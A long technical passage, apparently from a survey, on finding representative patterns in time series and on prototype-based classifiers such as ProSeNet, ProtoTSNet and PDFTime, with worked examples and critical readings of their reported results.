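The constraint doesn't fix the centres by itself, because many sets of curves add up to a flat line. The repeating pulse shows what else is going on. In a recording of 605 readings there are 600 windows of length six, but only six different ones, each occurring 100 times:

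| Start | Window |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| D | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 |
| F | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 |

With three clusters, pairing neighbours gives the lowest total error, either as AB, CD and EF or as BC, DE and FA. Both pairings have the same error, so the result depends on the random start. The centre of FA is (0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0), and the other five possible centres are the same shape shifted circularly. None of them reaches the pulse's height of 2, so the three "typical patterns" found in 600 windows of a perfectly regular pulse don't include the pulse itself.

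### Where the sine waves come from

The hump is also closer to a sine wave than the pulse is. P is the sum of its mean, a wave of height 1 that repeats every six readings, and a wave of height 0.33 that repeats every three. In the hump, those heights are 0.87 and 0.17. Averaging slightly misaligned windows weakens the faster wave more, while the slower wave, which spans exactly one window, remains.

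Keogh and Lin had seen the same thing in a well-known artificial data set with three shapes, called the cylinder (a plateau), the bell (a rising ramp) and the funnel (a falling ramp). Idé (2006), in *Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering*, repeated their experiment. He joined 30 examples of each shape, each 128 readings long, into one series and clustered all windows of length 128 into three groups. The cluster centres were three sine waves with a wavelength of 128, which did not resemble a cylinder, bell or funnel.

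Idé showed that k-means on sliding windows is closely related to finding the wave that carries most of the series' power. If one frequency dominates, the task reduces to clustering copies of a single sine wave that start at every possible point. The best k centres are then spaced 1/k of a wavelength apart. The three waves in his experiment were a third of a wavelength apart, as the three humps from the pulse are two readings apart in a cycle of six. He rejected the common view that the sine waves are merely what remains when many randomly varying examples blur together. Blurring would not explain why clustering the windows of a random walk can also produce sine waves, or why some series produce beats, in which two close frequencies combine into a wave that swells and fades.

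Alexeev and colleagues arrived at a similar explanation in 2025 and added a guarantee. They wrote the series as a sine wave plus a remainder,

$$x(t) = a + b\,\sin\frac{2\pi(t-c)}{w} + e(t)$$

and bounded how far the centres can stray from pure sine waves of length w. For a long series the bound begins to apply once the wave's height b is more than about twice the typical (root-mean-square) size of the remainder e, and it tightens as the wave grows. The proof covers three clusters and a close relative of k-means called spectral clustering, although they saw the same waves with more clusters.

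They attribute the instability to symmetry. When k-means fits three centres to thousands of points in a round cloud, any rotation of a good solution is equally good, so the solution carries little information about the cloud. The same problem arises with sliding windows over a nearly periodic series, because shifting all the centres by a few readings barely changes the error. They leave open whether some such symmetry causes every case of meaningless clustering.

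Two other failures depend on the window's length. The first is that short windows produce flat centres. Alexeev and colleagues took the logarithm of Apple's closing share price on 10,590 trading days and clustered all 100-day windows into ten groups. All ten centres were nearly constant, so they represented ten price levels rather than typical movements. Their theorem predicts flat centres for a random walk when the window is much shorter than the cube root of the series' length. That cube root is about 22 for the Apple series, so the theorem doesn't cover 100-day windows, and flat centres evidently occur under broader conditions than the theorem requires.

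When windows are very long, one can predict the clusters before seeing any data. The expected squared distance between two windows of a random walk grows with the time between them, so cutting the timeline into k equal intervals gives the k groups with the lowest expected error. For example, a random walk of 100 readings has 30 windows of length 71, and the predicted clusters for k = 3 are windows 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30. A particular walk can deviate from this prediction, but interval clusters were frequent in 1,000 simulated walks once the window took up a sizable part of the series.

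Such a centre, shown as a "typical pattern", may therefore be a by-product of the window, even when the match looks good. The hump from the pulse recording has a correlation of 0.84 with P, so a caption could truthfully report a high similarity to a pattern that never occurred. Z-normalisation doesn't help, because all six windows in the table have the same mean and standard deviation. A developer can test for the problem by rerunning the clustering from other random starts and by clustering a random walk of the same length. If the centres change between starts, or the random walk produces centres that look the same, the centres don't describe the recording.

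The argument depends on three conditions: every window belongs to a cluster, each centre is the average of its windows, and the windows cover every position. Cutting one segment per heartbeat violates the third condition, because the spike then always falls in the same place in the segment. Prototypes that a network learns with class labels usually violate the first two. Training moves them to wherever they help separate the classes, which may leave most of the recording unrepresented, so they need not cancel out. Some of the old problem returns, though, if a developer starts the prototypes from k-means centres or adds a strong penalty that pulls every window towards its nearest prototype.

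### Real segments and warped averages

A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to all the others. It's always a real segment, so its shape is one that a sensor recorded. Take a group of three: P, its late copy (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0) and the long peak (0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0). Under the Euclidean distance, the totals are 3.41 for both P and the late copy, and 2.83 for the long peak. The long peak is the medoid because it overlaps both of the others, although two of the three pulses are short. Under DTW all three distances are 0, so any member could be the medoid. Finding an exact medoid also takes a lot of computation if it means comparing every pair. The 81,123 training beats in the study by Suresh and colleagues would require 3.3 billion distances.

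*Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* (Cascione, Setzu and colleagues, 2026) describes PivotTree, a method that builds a decision tree in which each branch depends on how similar the input is to a chosen training example, called a pivot. The method selects two kinds of pivot. A descriptive pivot is the example most similar to the others of its class at that branch, in effect a medoid. A discriminative pivot is the example whose similarities to the others best split the classes. These may be different examples, since the most central member of a class doesn't necessarily distinguish it best from other classes.

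Their iris example shows how much the difference can matter to a reader. The rule labels a flower Versicolor if its similarity to one pivot exceeds 0.89. Otherwise, it labels the flower Virginica if its similarity to a second pivot exceeds 0.85, and Setosa if not. The rule may classify irises well, but the explanation for a Setosa consists of two flowers that it does not resemble, and the rule would probably also label other kinds of flower, such as daisies, as Setosa.

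Averages have one advantage over medoids, which is that they suppress noise. DTW barycentre averaging (DBA) tries to keep this advantage without blurring peaks that occur at different times. Ismail-Fawaz, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *ShapeDBA*, summarise the steps:

1. Start with a provisional average, for example one member of the group.
2. Align every member with it by DTW.
3. Replace each reading of the average with the mean of all the readings matched to it.
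4. Repeat from step 2 until the average stops changing.

For P and its late copy, the ordinary average is the hump with a height of 1.5. If DBA starts from P, it returns P itself, with the full height of 2. But like DTW, it ignores differences in duration. If the group consists of P and the long peak, DBA returns whichever of the two it started from, not a peak of average length. A cardiologist who read the width of a ventricular beat off such a prototype might be reading the width of whichever beat the algorithm started from.

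Warping can also add shapes to an average that none of the original series contain. DTW matches readings by their values and ignores what surrounds them, so it may match a reading on the way up with one on the way down. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found small false peaks in averages of recorded arm movements, both with DBA and with a version based on soft-DTW. The peaks disappeared with their alternative, ShapeDBA, which aligns readings by comparing the short stretches around them. They used stretches of 30 readings. A length of 1 would give ordinary DTW, and a very large length would give the Euclidean distance.

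That evidence is a picture from one data set. The larger test, on 123 data sets, measured how well clusters built around the averages matched known class labels, and ShapeDBA did better than earlier methods. Matching the labels doesn't show that the averages look real, for the same reason that an accurate distance measure need not capture likeness.

### Segments that recur

The matrix profile lists each segment's distance to its nearest neighbour in the series. It can reveal recurring patterns as well as anomalies, because segments that recur have low values. To avoid counting trivial matches, it ignores neighbours within an exclusion zone around each segment's own position. A strict zone rules out any overlap, but some implementations exclude only segments that start within a quarter of a window of each other.

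An algorithm that compares every segment of a long recording with every other can reuse most of its calculations. The z-normalised distance between two windows depends on their means, their standard deviations and the sum of the products of their corresponding readings. When both windows move one step, that sum loses one product and gains another, so each new distance takes the same small amount of computation whether the windows have 50 readings or 5,000.

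A low value proves only that a segment has one close match. A shape that occurs twice in a day scores as well as one that occurs 10,000 times. Mendoza-Cardenas, Silva and Brockmeier (2026), in *QSMP*, add the missing count. Their method, which they released in August 2026, combines the fast calculation behind the matrix profile with a clustering algorithm called Quick Shift, and works in four steps:

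1. Compute each segment's density, a count of the segments near it in which close ones weigh more. Segment i gets $f_i = \sum_j e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the z-normalised distance and σ sets how near is near.
2. Link each segment to its nearest neighbour among those with a higher density. The links form one tree, with the densest segment of all at its root.
3. Cut every link longer than a threshold τ, so that the tree falls apart into clusters.
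4. Show the densest segment of each cluster.

The result is always a stretch of the actual recording, with its time of occurrence. Nobody has to fix the number of clusters in advance, and changing τ afterwards doesn't require recalculating the distances. The program also never stores the full table of distances, which would have about 34 trillion entries for one recording with 5.8 million readings.

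Several adjustments deal with problems specific to windows. One allows for a small shift in time in the distance used for the links. Another lowers the density of windows that contain only the edge of a waveform. Such a window is mostly flat, and z-normalisation makes it look like many other nearly flat windows, so without the correction it could be chosen as a representative without representing any particular pattern.

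To test the method, Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues built artificial recordings from six short wave shapes, with frequencies from 1 to 150 Hz. Each recording contained 1,000 of these waves plus noise, and the slow shapes were far more common than the fast ones. The waves followed one another without gaps in the easier version, but arrived at random times and often overlapped in the harder one. They compared QSMP with Snippet-Finder, which picks segments that together cover as much of the series as possible, and with a k-means variant that tolerates shifts.

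| Method | Shapes found, of 6 (easier) | Likeness to true shape (easier) | Shapes found, of 6 (harder) | Likeness to true shape (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSMP | 5.9 | 0.97 | 4.7 | 0.83 |
| Snippet-Finder | 3.6 | 0.87 | 4.7 | 0.77 |
| Shift-tolerant k-means | 2.9 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.56 |

The figures are averages over 20 recordings, and a likeness of 1 means an identical shape. QSMP leads clearly in the easier version but only modestly when waves overlap, as they do in most real signals. The test was also easier for every method than a real recording would be, because each was given the correct number of patterns (six) and the correct segment length (one second), which are unknown in practice.

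On a public benchmark of 100 series that each switch from one kind of behaviour to another, QSMP chose one segment from each side of the switch in 82 series and Snippet-Finder did so in 84, which is no real difference. The k-means variant did so in 38, fewer than the about 47 expected from picking at random. On recordings from electrodes on the brain of a patient with epilepsy, QSMP returned sharper shapes than k-means, including some that resemble known signs of seizures, but whether the shapes are clinically meaningful is untested.

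### Patterns too rare to be chosen

Methods that look for representative segments favour common patterns. In the harder artificial recordings, the 150 Hz wave took up about 0.3% of the signal. Snippet-Finder gains almost nothing by covering such a small part, and in most recordings none of its segments resembled that wave. The k-means variant placed several of its six centres on the slowest waves and rarely found the fastest.

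Averaging similar segments to reduce noise can distort a rare pattern. Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues averaged each segment they found with its ten nearest matches. For the common 5 Hz wave, this raised the similarity to the true shape from 0.72 to 0.99. But the 150 Hz wave occurred only three times in that recording, so its ten matches included at least seven unrelated stretches, and the similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80.

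In the heartbeat data of Suresh and colleagues, fusion beats make up 0.8% of the total, or about 650 training beats. Ten prototypes chosen to represent as many beats as possible could easily leave them all out. A doctor would then see a fusion beat matched to a distant normal or ventricular prototype, and might mistake a known kind of beat for an anomaly.

One response is to show what the prototypes miss. In 2016, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo proposed MMD-critic, which selects prototypes together with "criticisms", training examples from regions that the prototypes represent badly. Its name comes from the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ. With M training examples $x_i$, K prototypes $p_j$ and a similarity score s, it gives each example x the value

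$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s(x,p_j)$$

The value is positive where the data are denser than the prototypes and negative where the prototypes are denser. The method favours criticisms whose values are far from zero.

Criticisms don't guarantee that rare patterns appear. Suppose that two beats have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise, and that all ten prototypes are normal beats. Since 89.3% of the data are normal, a normal beat gets a value of 0.893 − 1 = −0.107, while a fusion beat gets 0.008. If the method considered only the size of this value, the first criticisms would be more normal beats. It also favors criticisms that differ from one another, which makes fusion beats more likely to be chosen. Selecting representatives separately within each class, as PivotTree does with its descriptive pivots, ensures that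 fusion beats are included, but only because physicians had already labeled them as a separate class.

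## Classifiers that learn their own prototypes

The methods so far pick representatives first and classify in a later step. A prototype network learns its prototypes and its classifier at the same time. The prototypes usually start as random lists of numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network until comparing an input with them gives the right class.

### From distances to a class

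Li and colleagues set out the basic design in 2017, and later networks mostly keep its steps:

1. **Encode** the series x, which gives an embedding h = f(x).
2. **Compare** h with each prototype $p_j$, a list of numbers of the same length, and record the distance $d_j$.
3. **Score** each distance, so that closer prototypes get higher numbers.
4. **Weigh** the scores for each class c by multiplying each one by a learned weight $w_{cj}$ and adding up the results.
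5. **Convert** the totals into shares that add up to one, and output the class with the largest share.

Ming and Qu (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, working with Panpan Xu and Liu Ren of Bosch, turned this design into ProSeNet, a network for sequences. It calculates steps 2 to 5 as

$$d_j^2=\lVert h-p_j\rVert^2,\qquad a_j=\exp(-d_j^2),\qquad z_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j,\qquad \hat y_c=\frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

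and allows no negative weights, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class.

Suppose a heartbeat's squared distance is 2 from a normal prototype N, 0.25 from a ventricular prototype V1 and 1 from a second ventricular prototype V2. Its scores are 0.14, 0.78 and 0.37. If N has a weight of 4 for the normal class, V1 and V2 each have a weight of 3 for the ventricular class, and all other weights are 0, the totals are 0.54 for normal and 3.44 for ventricular. The ventricular class gets a share of 95%. The explanation is each prototype's contribution to these totals, which is 2.34 for V1, 1.10 for V2 and 0.54 for N.

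Li and colleagues skip step 3 and apply the weights directly to the squared distances. If each class has one prototype with a weight of −1, the nearest prototype always determines the class. When the network learns its own weights, several other prototypes can together outweigh the nearest one. On handwritten digits, their network with 15 prototypes classified 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.24% and 99.23% for two similar networks without a prototype layer, so the design barely reduced accuracy on that easy task.

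### What training rewards

Training lowers the loss, which is a sum of penalties. The main penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the share that the correct class receives. For the heartbeat above, it is about 0.05 if the beat is ventricular and about 3 if it is normal.

Cross-entropy alone doesn't require a prototype to resemble anything. Li and colleagues therefore added two terms that pull prototypes and training data together:

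$$R_{\text{clustering}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\lVert f(x_i)-p_j\rVert^2 \qquad R_{\text{evidence}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\lVert p_j-f(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The clustering term penalises training examples that are far from every prototype, and the evidence term penalises prototypes that are far from every training example. Suppose the training embeddings lie on a line at 0 and 10. With two prototypes at 0, the evidence term is zero, but the clustering term penalises the embedding at 10, whose squared distance from the nearest prototype is 100. With prototypes at 0, 10 and 50, the clustering term is zero, but the evidence term penalises the prototype at 50, which has no training embedding nearby.

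Low values of both terms after training don't show that inputs resemble their prototypes, because the encoder is also trained and can shrink the embeddings as the prototypes shrink. For example, dividing every embedding and every prototype by 10 cuts both terms to a hundredth of their original values without making any two heartbeats more alike.

ProtoTSNet, the network by Małkus and colleagues, brings in the class labels. Its clustering term asks each training series to contain at least one segment close to a prototype of its own class. A separation term pushes segments away from the prototypes of other classes:

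$$L_{\text{separation}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j\,\notin\,\text{class of }i}\;\min_{s}\lVert s-p_j\rVert^2$$

where s runs over the embedded segments of series i. The minus sign means that a greater distance lowers the loss. Małkus and colleagues also list a negative weight for this term, −0.008. Taken literally, the two minus signs cancel and reward closeness to the wrong classes, so anyone rebuilding the network from the formulas should keep only one of them. The clustering term has a weight of 0.08, ten times as large.

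A third kind of term keeps prototypes apart from one another. Ming and Qu found that once there were more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes, training often produced near-duplicates. They penalise every pair that is closer than a threshold $d_{\min}$:

$$R_{\text{diversity}}=\sum_{i<j}\max\left(0,\;d_{\min}-\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert\right)^2$$

With a threshold of 2, a pair 0.5 apart costs 2.25, a pair 1.9 apart costs 0.01, and pairs further apart cost nothing.

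Gee and colleagues instead use $1/(\ln D+\varepsilon)$, where D is the average squared distance between each prototype and its nearest neighbour among the others, and ε is a small constant. This penalty keeps shrinking as the prototypes move apart, from 0.43 at D = 10 to 0.22 at D = 100, so it always favours more separation, but with less and less force. Near D = 1 the denominator crosses zero, and the formula jumps from a huge penalty to a huge reward as D falls. It therefore works as intended only while D stays above that point.

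The last layer's weights usually have a separate penalty. ProSeNet penalises all of these weights, which pushes many to zero and shortens the explanations. ProtoTSNet penalises only the negative ones, because they lead to awkward explanations such as "this is class 1 because it does not resemble a pattern of class 2".

### Drawing a prototype or borrowing a real one

A trained prototype is a list of numbers. Li and colleagues use a decoder to turn it into a signal that people can look at. The decoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each input from its embedding. It is continuous, so nearby embeddings should give similar outputs. The evidence term keeps every prototype near some training embedding, so each decoded prototype should look like a plausible input.

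Gee and colleagues tried this on ECG, breathing and speech recordings. They drew each recording as an image, to mimic what a clinician sees, and discarded ECG and breathing recordings in which no heartbeat or breath was visible. The ECGs were 15-second clips from premature babies, in three classes based on how far the heart had slowed. The breathing signals were 60-second clips, in three classes based on the length of the pauses between breaths. The speech data were 2,000 clips of four people speaking the digits 0 to 9.

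| Weight of diversity penalty | ECG accuracy | Breathing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 ± 0.1% | 81.4 ± 3.6% |
| 500 | 92.7 ± 1.0% | 82.3 ± 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 92.4 ± 1.3% | 77.1 ± 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 93.1 ± 0.4% | 80.2 ± 2.5% |

The penalty made little consistent difference to accuracy, though in the speech tests accuracy was similar or slightly better with it. The accuracy figures are probably a little high because they come from the point in training with the best test accuracy. The penalty is more useful for what the prototypes show. In the class with the slowest heart rates, one prototype showed beats that gradually moved further apart and another showed a single sudden pause. A doctor would want to distinguish these two patterns, but both have the same label.

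When Gee and colleagues used more prototypes, the classifier's accuracy rose, but the pictures went from nearly perfect to noisy.

A decoder can produce a signal that never occurred. If a prototype lies between the embeddings of a trace with an early pause and one with a late pause, the decoded signal may show two faint pauses, or one in the middle. Training also encourages blurry reconstructions because it minimises the squared error between the original and the reconstruction. This error penalises a slightly misplaced spike more than a missing one, as with the pulse P and its late copy.

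The decoder is also not used in the prediction. The network computes distances from the prototype's numbers, so a worse decoder would change every picture without changing any classification.

#### Projection onto training data

Ming and Qu dropped the decoder because its output may not be a meaningful sequence. Instead, ProSeNet projects its prototypes onto the training data every four rounds of training, so that each prototype corresponds to a real example.

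ProSeNet was tested on single heartbeats recorded at 125 readings per second, with the four classes described earlier plus the "unknown" class. The model started with 30 prototypes, and the 7 with the smallest weights were dropped.

| Network | Accuracy | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | 97.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Same kind of encoder, no prototypes | 98.0% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
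| Convolutional network | 97.5% | 86.3% | 90.0% |

Precision is the share of beats assigned to a class that belong there, and recall is the share of beats in a class that the network finds. Averaged over classes, ProSeNet had higher recall but lower precision than the same kind of encoder without prototypes. The nearly equal accuracies don't reflect this difference because most beats are normal. Two cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful. One prototype showed a ventricular beat with a strong contraction followed by a long pause.

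Projection guarantees that a prototype matches a real training example, but it does so by moving the prototype. Suppose training has placed a prototype at 0 on a line and the nearest training embedding is at 1. Projection moves the prototype to 1, which lowers the score of an input at −0.5 from exp(−0.25) = 0.78 to exp(−2.25) = 0.11. If several inputs depended on that prototype, their predicted classes may change. More training can correct this, but if it changes the encoder, the example's embedding moves too and the prototype must be projected again.

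The training example shown in place of a prototype also has incidental features, such as a burst of muscle noise, and the display does not distinguish them from the pattern that matters. For sequences of separate events, such as fault codes from a car, Ming and Qu shorten each example by deleting events as long as its embedding stays close to the prototype. On protein sequences, this cut the average length from 274.5 to 130.7 symbols with no significant loss of accuracy. They did not apply it to heartbeats, where deleting readings would change the timing.

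Because the prototypes are real examples, experts can also edit them. ProSeNet users can delete a prototype, revise it or add one from experience, and the network then retrains with these choices fixed, without projecting them. But neither projection nor editing ensures that two signals with close embeddings look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) misled an image version of the design with crafted noise and with JPEG compression.

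### ProtoTSNet and signals with many channels

ProtoTSNet compares segments, whereas ProSeNet compares whole heartbeats. Its encoder also handles channels that may be largely unrelated. The red, green and blue channels of a photograph usually all matter, but a factory recording may contain one informative sensor and nine irrelevant ones. An ordinary convolutional encoder mixes all the channels from the first layer.

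ProtoTSNet delays that mixing by making several copies of the input, normally 32, and blanking out a random selection of channels in each. The reception parameter, r, sets the share of channels each copy keeps, with the number of channels rounded down. With 10 channels and r = 0.5, each copy keeps 5. Each copy then passes through its own small encoder (grouped convolution), which produces one number per time step. A final layer mixes the 32 resulting series, one time step at a time.

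The rounding matters when there are few channels. With two channels and r = 0.9, each encoder receives only one channel, so the network can't combine the two before the mixing layer. With three channels and r = 0.25, the rule as printed leaves no channels. The search for settings selected that combination for one data set, so either the software departs from the rule there or the network had no input.

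The mixing weights also yield an importance for each channel. If $\delta_{im}$ is 1 when encoder i receives channel m and 0 otherwise, and $v_{ik}$ is the weight from encoder i to output k of the mixing layer, the importance is

$$I_m=\sum_{k}\left|\sum_{i}\delta_{im}\,v_{ik}\right|$$

An irrelevant channel can score highly just because it shares encoders with a relevant one, and a larger r makes this more likely. The importance score also describes the whole network, so it can't show which channel mattered for a particular prototype or patient.

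#### One score per prototype

Each prototype covers a fixed number of time steps, L. ProtoTSNet compares it with every segment of that length in the encoded series and keeps only the best match:

$$\text{score}_j=\max_{s}\;\log\frac{\lVert s-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert s-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. This score behaves quite differently from ProSeNet's at short distances, as the following values for ε = 0.0001 show.

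| Distance | ProSeNet's score | ProtoTSNet's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

ProtoTSNet's score doubles over the last tenth of a unit of distance to the prototype, so a near-perfect match can outweigh several good ones. Both scores approach zero far from the prototype, which matters for recognising atypical inputs. Taking the maximum also discards where a pattern occurs and how often, so a pulse gets the same score whether it occurs once or fifty times, at the start or at the end.

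#### The training cycle

Training begins with 50 rounds in which the encoder learns, together with a decoder, to reconstruct the input. The decoder is no longer needed after that. The main training then goes as follows:

1. Train only the prototypes and the mixing layer for 50 rounds, so that the prototypes adapt to the existing embeddings.
2. Train the encoder, the mixing layer and the prototypes together.
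3. Project each prototype onto the nearest training segment.
4. Train only the last layer, so that its weights suit the moved prototypes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run four times.

Step 4 keeps the encoder fixed, so the network still uses the exact embeddings of the segments found by the final projection. The last layer starts with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class.

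#### A prototype that covers irrelevant signal

Małkus and colleagues first tested the network on artificial series of 100 time steps with three channels. In the first 40 steps, two channels contained sawtooth and rectangular patterns that identified the series as one of four classes. The remaining 60 steps were random, and the third channel was irrelevant throughout. With one prototype of 20 steps per class, the network classified every test series correctly and gave the third channel low importance.

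The prototype for class 3 extended well into the random part, although its 20 steps would have fit easily within the 40 informative ones. The random steps add about the same distance for inputs of every class, so the prototype's few informative steps are enough to separate the classes, and moving it would reduce cross-entropy only slightly. A person shown this prototype would mistake the random tail for part of the pattern.

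Małkus and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller in real data, where the irrelevant parts vary between inputs. But the random steps in this test also varied between inputs, so the test doesn't support that expectation.

#### Results on 30 data sets

ProtoTSNet was then compared with seven other methods on the 30 multivariate data sets in the University of East Anglia (UEA) archive, with ten prototypes per class. The seven included ROCKET, which classifies with many random filters and does not provide explanations, and LITEMVTime, a neural network with saliency maps added afterwards.

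| Method | Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | Data sets not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | none | 2.73 | 4 |
| LITEMVTime | post hoc | 3.03 | 1 |
| ProtoTSNet | ante hoc | 3.90 | 0 |
| TapNet | none | 4.33 | 0 |
| Shapelets | ante hoc | 4.43 | 5 |
| PETSC | ante hoc | 5.30 | 5 |
| MTEX-CNN | post hoc | 5.73 | 0 |
| XCM | post hoc | 6.00 | 0 |

Małkus and colleagues conclude that ProtoTSNet is the best of the ante hoc methods, but this depends on their decision to rank runs that needed too much computation last. On the 25 data sets that the shapelet method completed, it was more accurate than ProtoTSNet on 13, less accurate on 11 and tied on one. ProtoTSNet's advantage over the shapelet method is that it always finished, not that it was more accurate. Ranking unfinished runs last also improves ProtoTSNet's standing against ROCKET, which was more accurate on 19 of the 26 data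 sets it completed.

With eight methods and 30 data sets, average ranks must differ by about 1.9 to be significantly different. ProtoTSNet is therefore significantly better than only XCM, and not significantly worse than any method. Results differ far more on individual data sets. On worm-movement recordings, ProtoTSNet reached 38.9% and ROCKET 90.8%, while on bird sounds ProtoTSNet led with 68.8% to ROCKET's 52.0%.

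The settings that produced these accuracies don't always give readable explanations. The search for the best prototype length selected the entire series on 10 of the 30 data sets, so the prototypes there were whole recordings rather than parts of them. On the bird sounds, it selected 1% of the 270 time steps, or about three readings in each of 1,345 channels.

The evidence for the masks is weaker than the evidence for the network as a whole. Among four variants, the one with masks and initial reconstruction training had an average rank of 1.90, which was not significantly better than the 2.33 of an ordinary encoder with neither. The variant with masks but no initial training did worst, at 3.03.

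### A right answer with the wrong match

An explanation that shows only the closest prototype assumes that this prototype belongs to the predicted class. Małkus and colleagues tested a similar assumption on Libras, a 15-class dataset of hand movements from Brazilian Sign Language. They used two prototypes per class to make the results easier to inspect, and counted how often the highest-scoring prototype belonged to the input's true class. The median across classes was 90%. Five classes were at 97% or above, but class 7 was at 40% and class 2 at 8%.

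The network can still be right in such cases, because the last layer adds up all the scores. Take two classes, A and B, with two prototypes each and the starting weights of 1 and −0.5:

| Prototype | Score | Contribution to class A | Contribution to class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.5 | 2.50 | −1.25 |
| A2 | 2.4 | 2.40 | −1.20 |
| B1 | 3.0 | −1.50 | 3.00 |
| B2 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 3.25 | 0.85 |

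The best match is B1, but class A gets a share of 92%. Two good matches have outvoted one slightly better match.

The same result can also occur because the weight from a class B prototype to class A is free to become positive during training, which Małkus and colleagues saw happen to some weights. The prototype then counts as evidence for class A, despite its label. They also found that a class's two prototypes were sometimes almost the same piece of the same training series, so A1 and A2 in the example could be one pattern counted twice.

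The published figures don't show how often the network classified a gesture correctly when its best match came from the wrong class, but they do allow a minimum to be calculated. If every class has the same number of test gestures, the best match came from the true class for about 81% of gestures. The network classified 85.6% correctly, so it must have classified at least 4% correctly even though their best match came from another class. The figures don't show how many class 2 gestures it classified correctly.

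Someone who saw only B1 beside the input would draw the wrong conclusion. They might think the network had made a mistake and overrule a correct answer, or they might trust the answer and decide that B1 shows what class A looks like. Either way, they would miss A1 and A2, the actual reasons for the answer. For class 2 of the Libras data, nearly every such display would show a movement from another class. Listing each prototype's score, weight and contribution, as in the heartbeat example for ProSeNet, would avoid this problem, but the list would be long with 30 prototypes and 15 classes.

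Removing negative weights makes the sum easier to read but doesn't fix the mismatch. When Małkus and colleagues raised the penalty on negative weights tenfold, nearly all of those weights went to zero and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.2%. The share of best matches from the true class hardly changed, which makes sense because the penalty acts on the weights, not on the distances used to pick the best match.

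### Prototypes as running averages

In ProSeNet and ProtoTSNet, prototypes move wherever they reduce the loss. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, developed an alternative called PDFTime, which came out in May 2026 despite the 2025 conference date on the paper. Its prototypes start as random directions, and each one then follows a running average of the embeddings of its class:

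$$p_{\text{new}}=\gamma\,p_{\text{old}}+(1-\gamma)\,\bar h$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average embedding of the class's examples in the current batch, with more weight on those similar to the prototype. The factor γ starts at 1, which keeps the prototypes fixed, then falls to 0.99 and slowly rises towards 0.999. At 0.99 a batch's influence halves after about 69 updates, and at 0.999 after about 693. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) uses a similar approach for images, clustering their features because learned part-prototypes tend to repeat the same concepts.

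PDFTime also replaces distance with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Multiplying an embedding by ten doesn't change its similarity to any prototype, so any information the encoder stores in an embedding's length can't affect the match, much as z-normalisation removes height from a signal.

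There is no last layer of learned weights. The score of class c combines the similarities to that class's own K prototypes:

$$s_c=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(\frac{\cos(h,p_{ck})}{T}\right)$$

A prototype therefore has no learned weight for or against other classes, which removes one source of confusion in ProtoTSNet. The class with the nearest prototype can still lose, depending on the temperature T. Suppose an input has similarities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 to class A's prototypes, and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to class B's. Class A wins by 1.70 to 1.54 when T = 1, but class B wins by 9.00 to 7.10 when T = 0.1.

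Song and colleagues report that PDFTime averaged 78.3% accuracy on ten UEA data sets, against 76.9% for the best of nine rivals, and had the top result on 80 of 128 single-channel data sets. ProtoTSNet averaged 67.2% on the same ten UEA data sets in its own tests. The rivals' figures come from earlier publications and PDFTime's come from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

The tests of PDFTime's parts are more informative about explanations:

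| Version | Average accuracy on ten UEA data sets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear output layer, no prototypes | 75.4% |
| Prototypes trained by gradient descent | 76.1% |
| Random prototypes that never move | 76.7% |
| Full PDFTime | 78.3% |

Prototypes fixed at arbitrary values did slightly better than trained ones. This is possible because the encoder learns to map inputs from each class towards that class's prototypes, whatever their directions. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that a classifier's prototypes represent typical patterns.

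Full PDFTime ties its prototypes to the data through the averages, but it never projects them onto a training example. Song and colleagues plot prototypes beside real series and call the link between the two "direct and lossless", yet they don't describe a decoder or any other step that turns a prototype into a signal. They acknowledge that what the encoder does remains implicit. A developer could show real signals by displaying the nearest training examples, but these would not be the prototypes used in the prediction.

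### Adding prototypes to a finished network

All of these designs require training a new classifier. Das, Xu and colleagues developed ProtoFac for existing networks in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks through Prototype Factorization*. Xu and Ren worked on ProSeNet before ProtoFac. A related patent application, *Deep Neural Networks via Prototype Factorization* (Dai, Das and colleagues, 2022), outlines the procedure for images, which is to choose an internal layer, run the data through the network, and collect and factorise the layer's activations.

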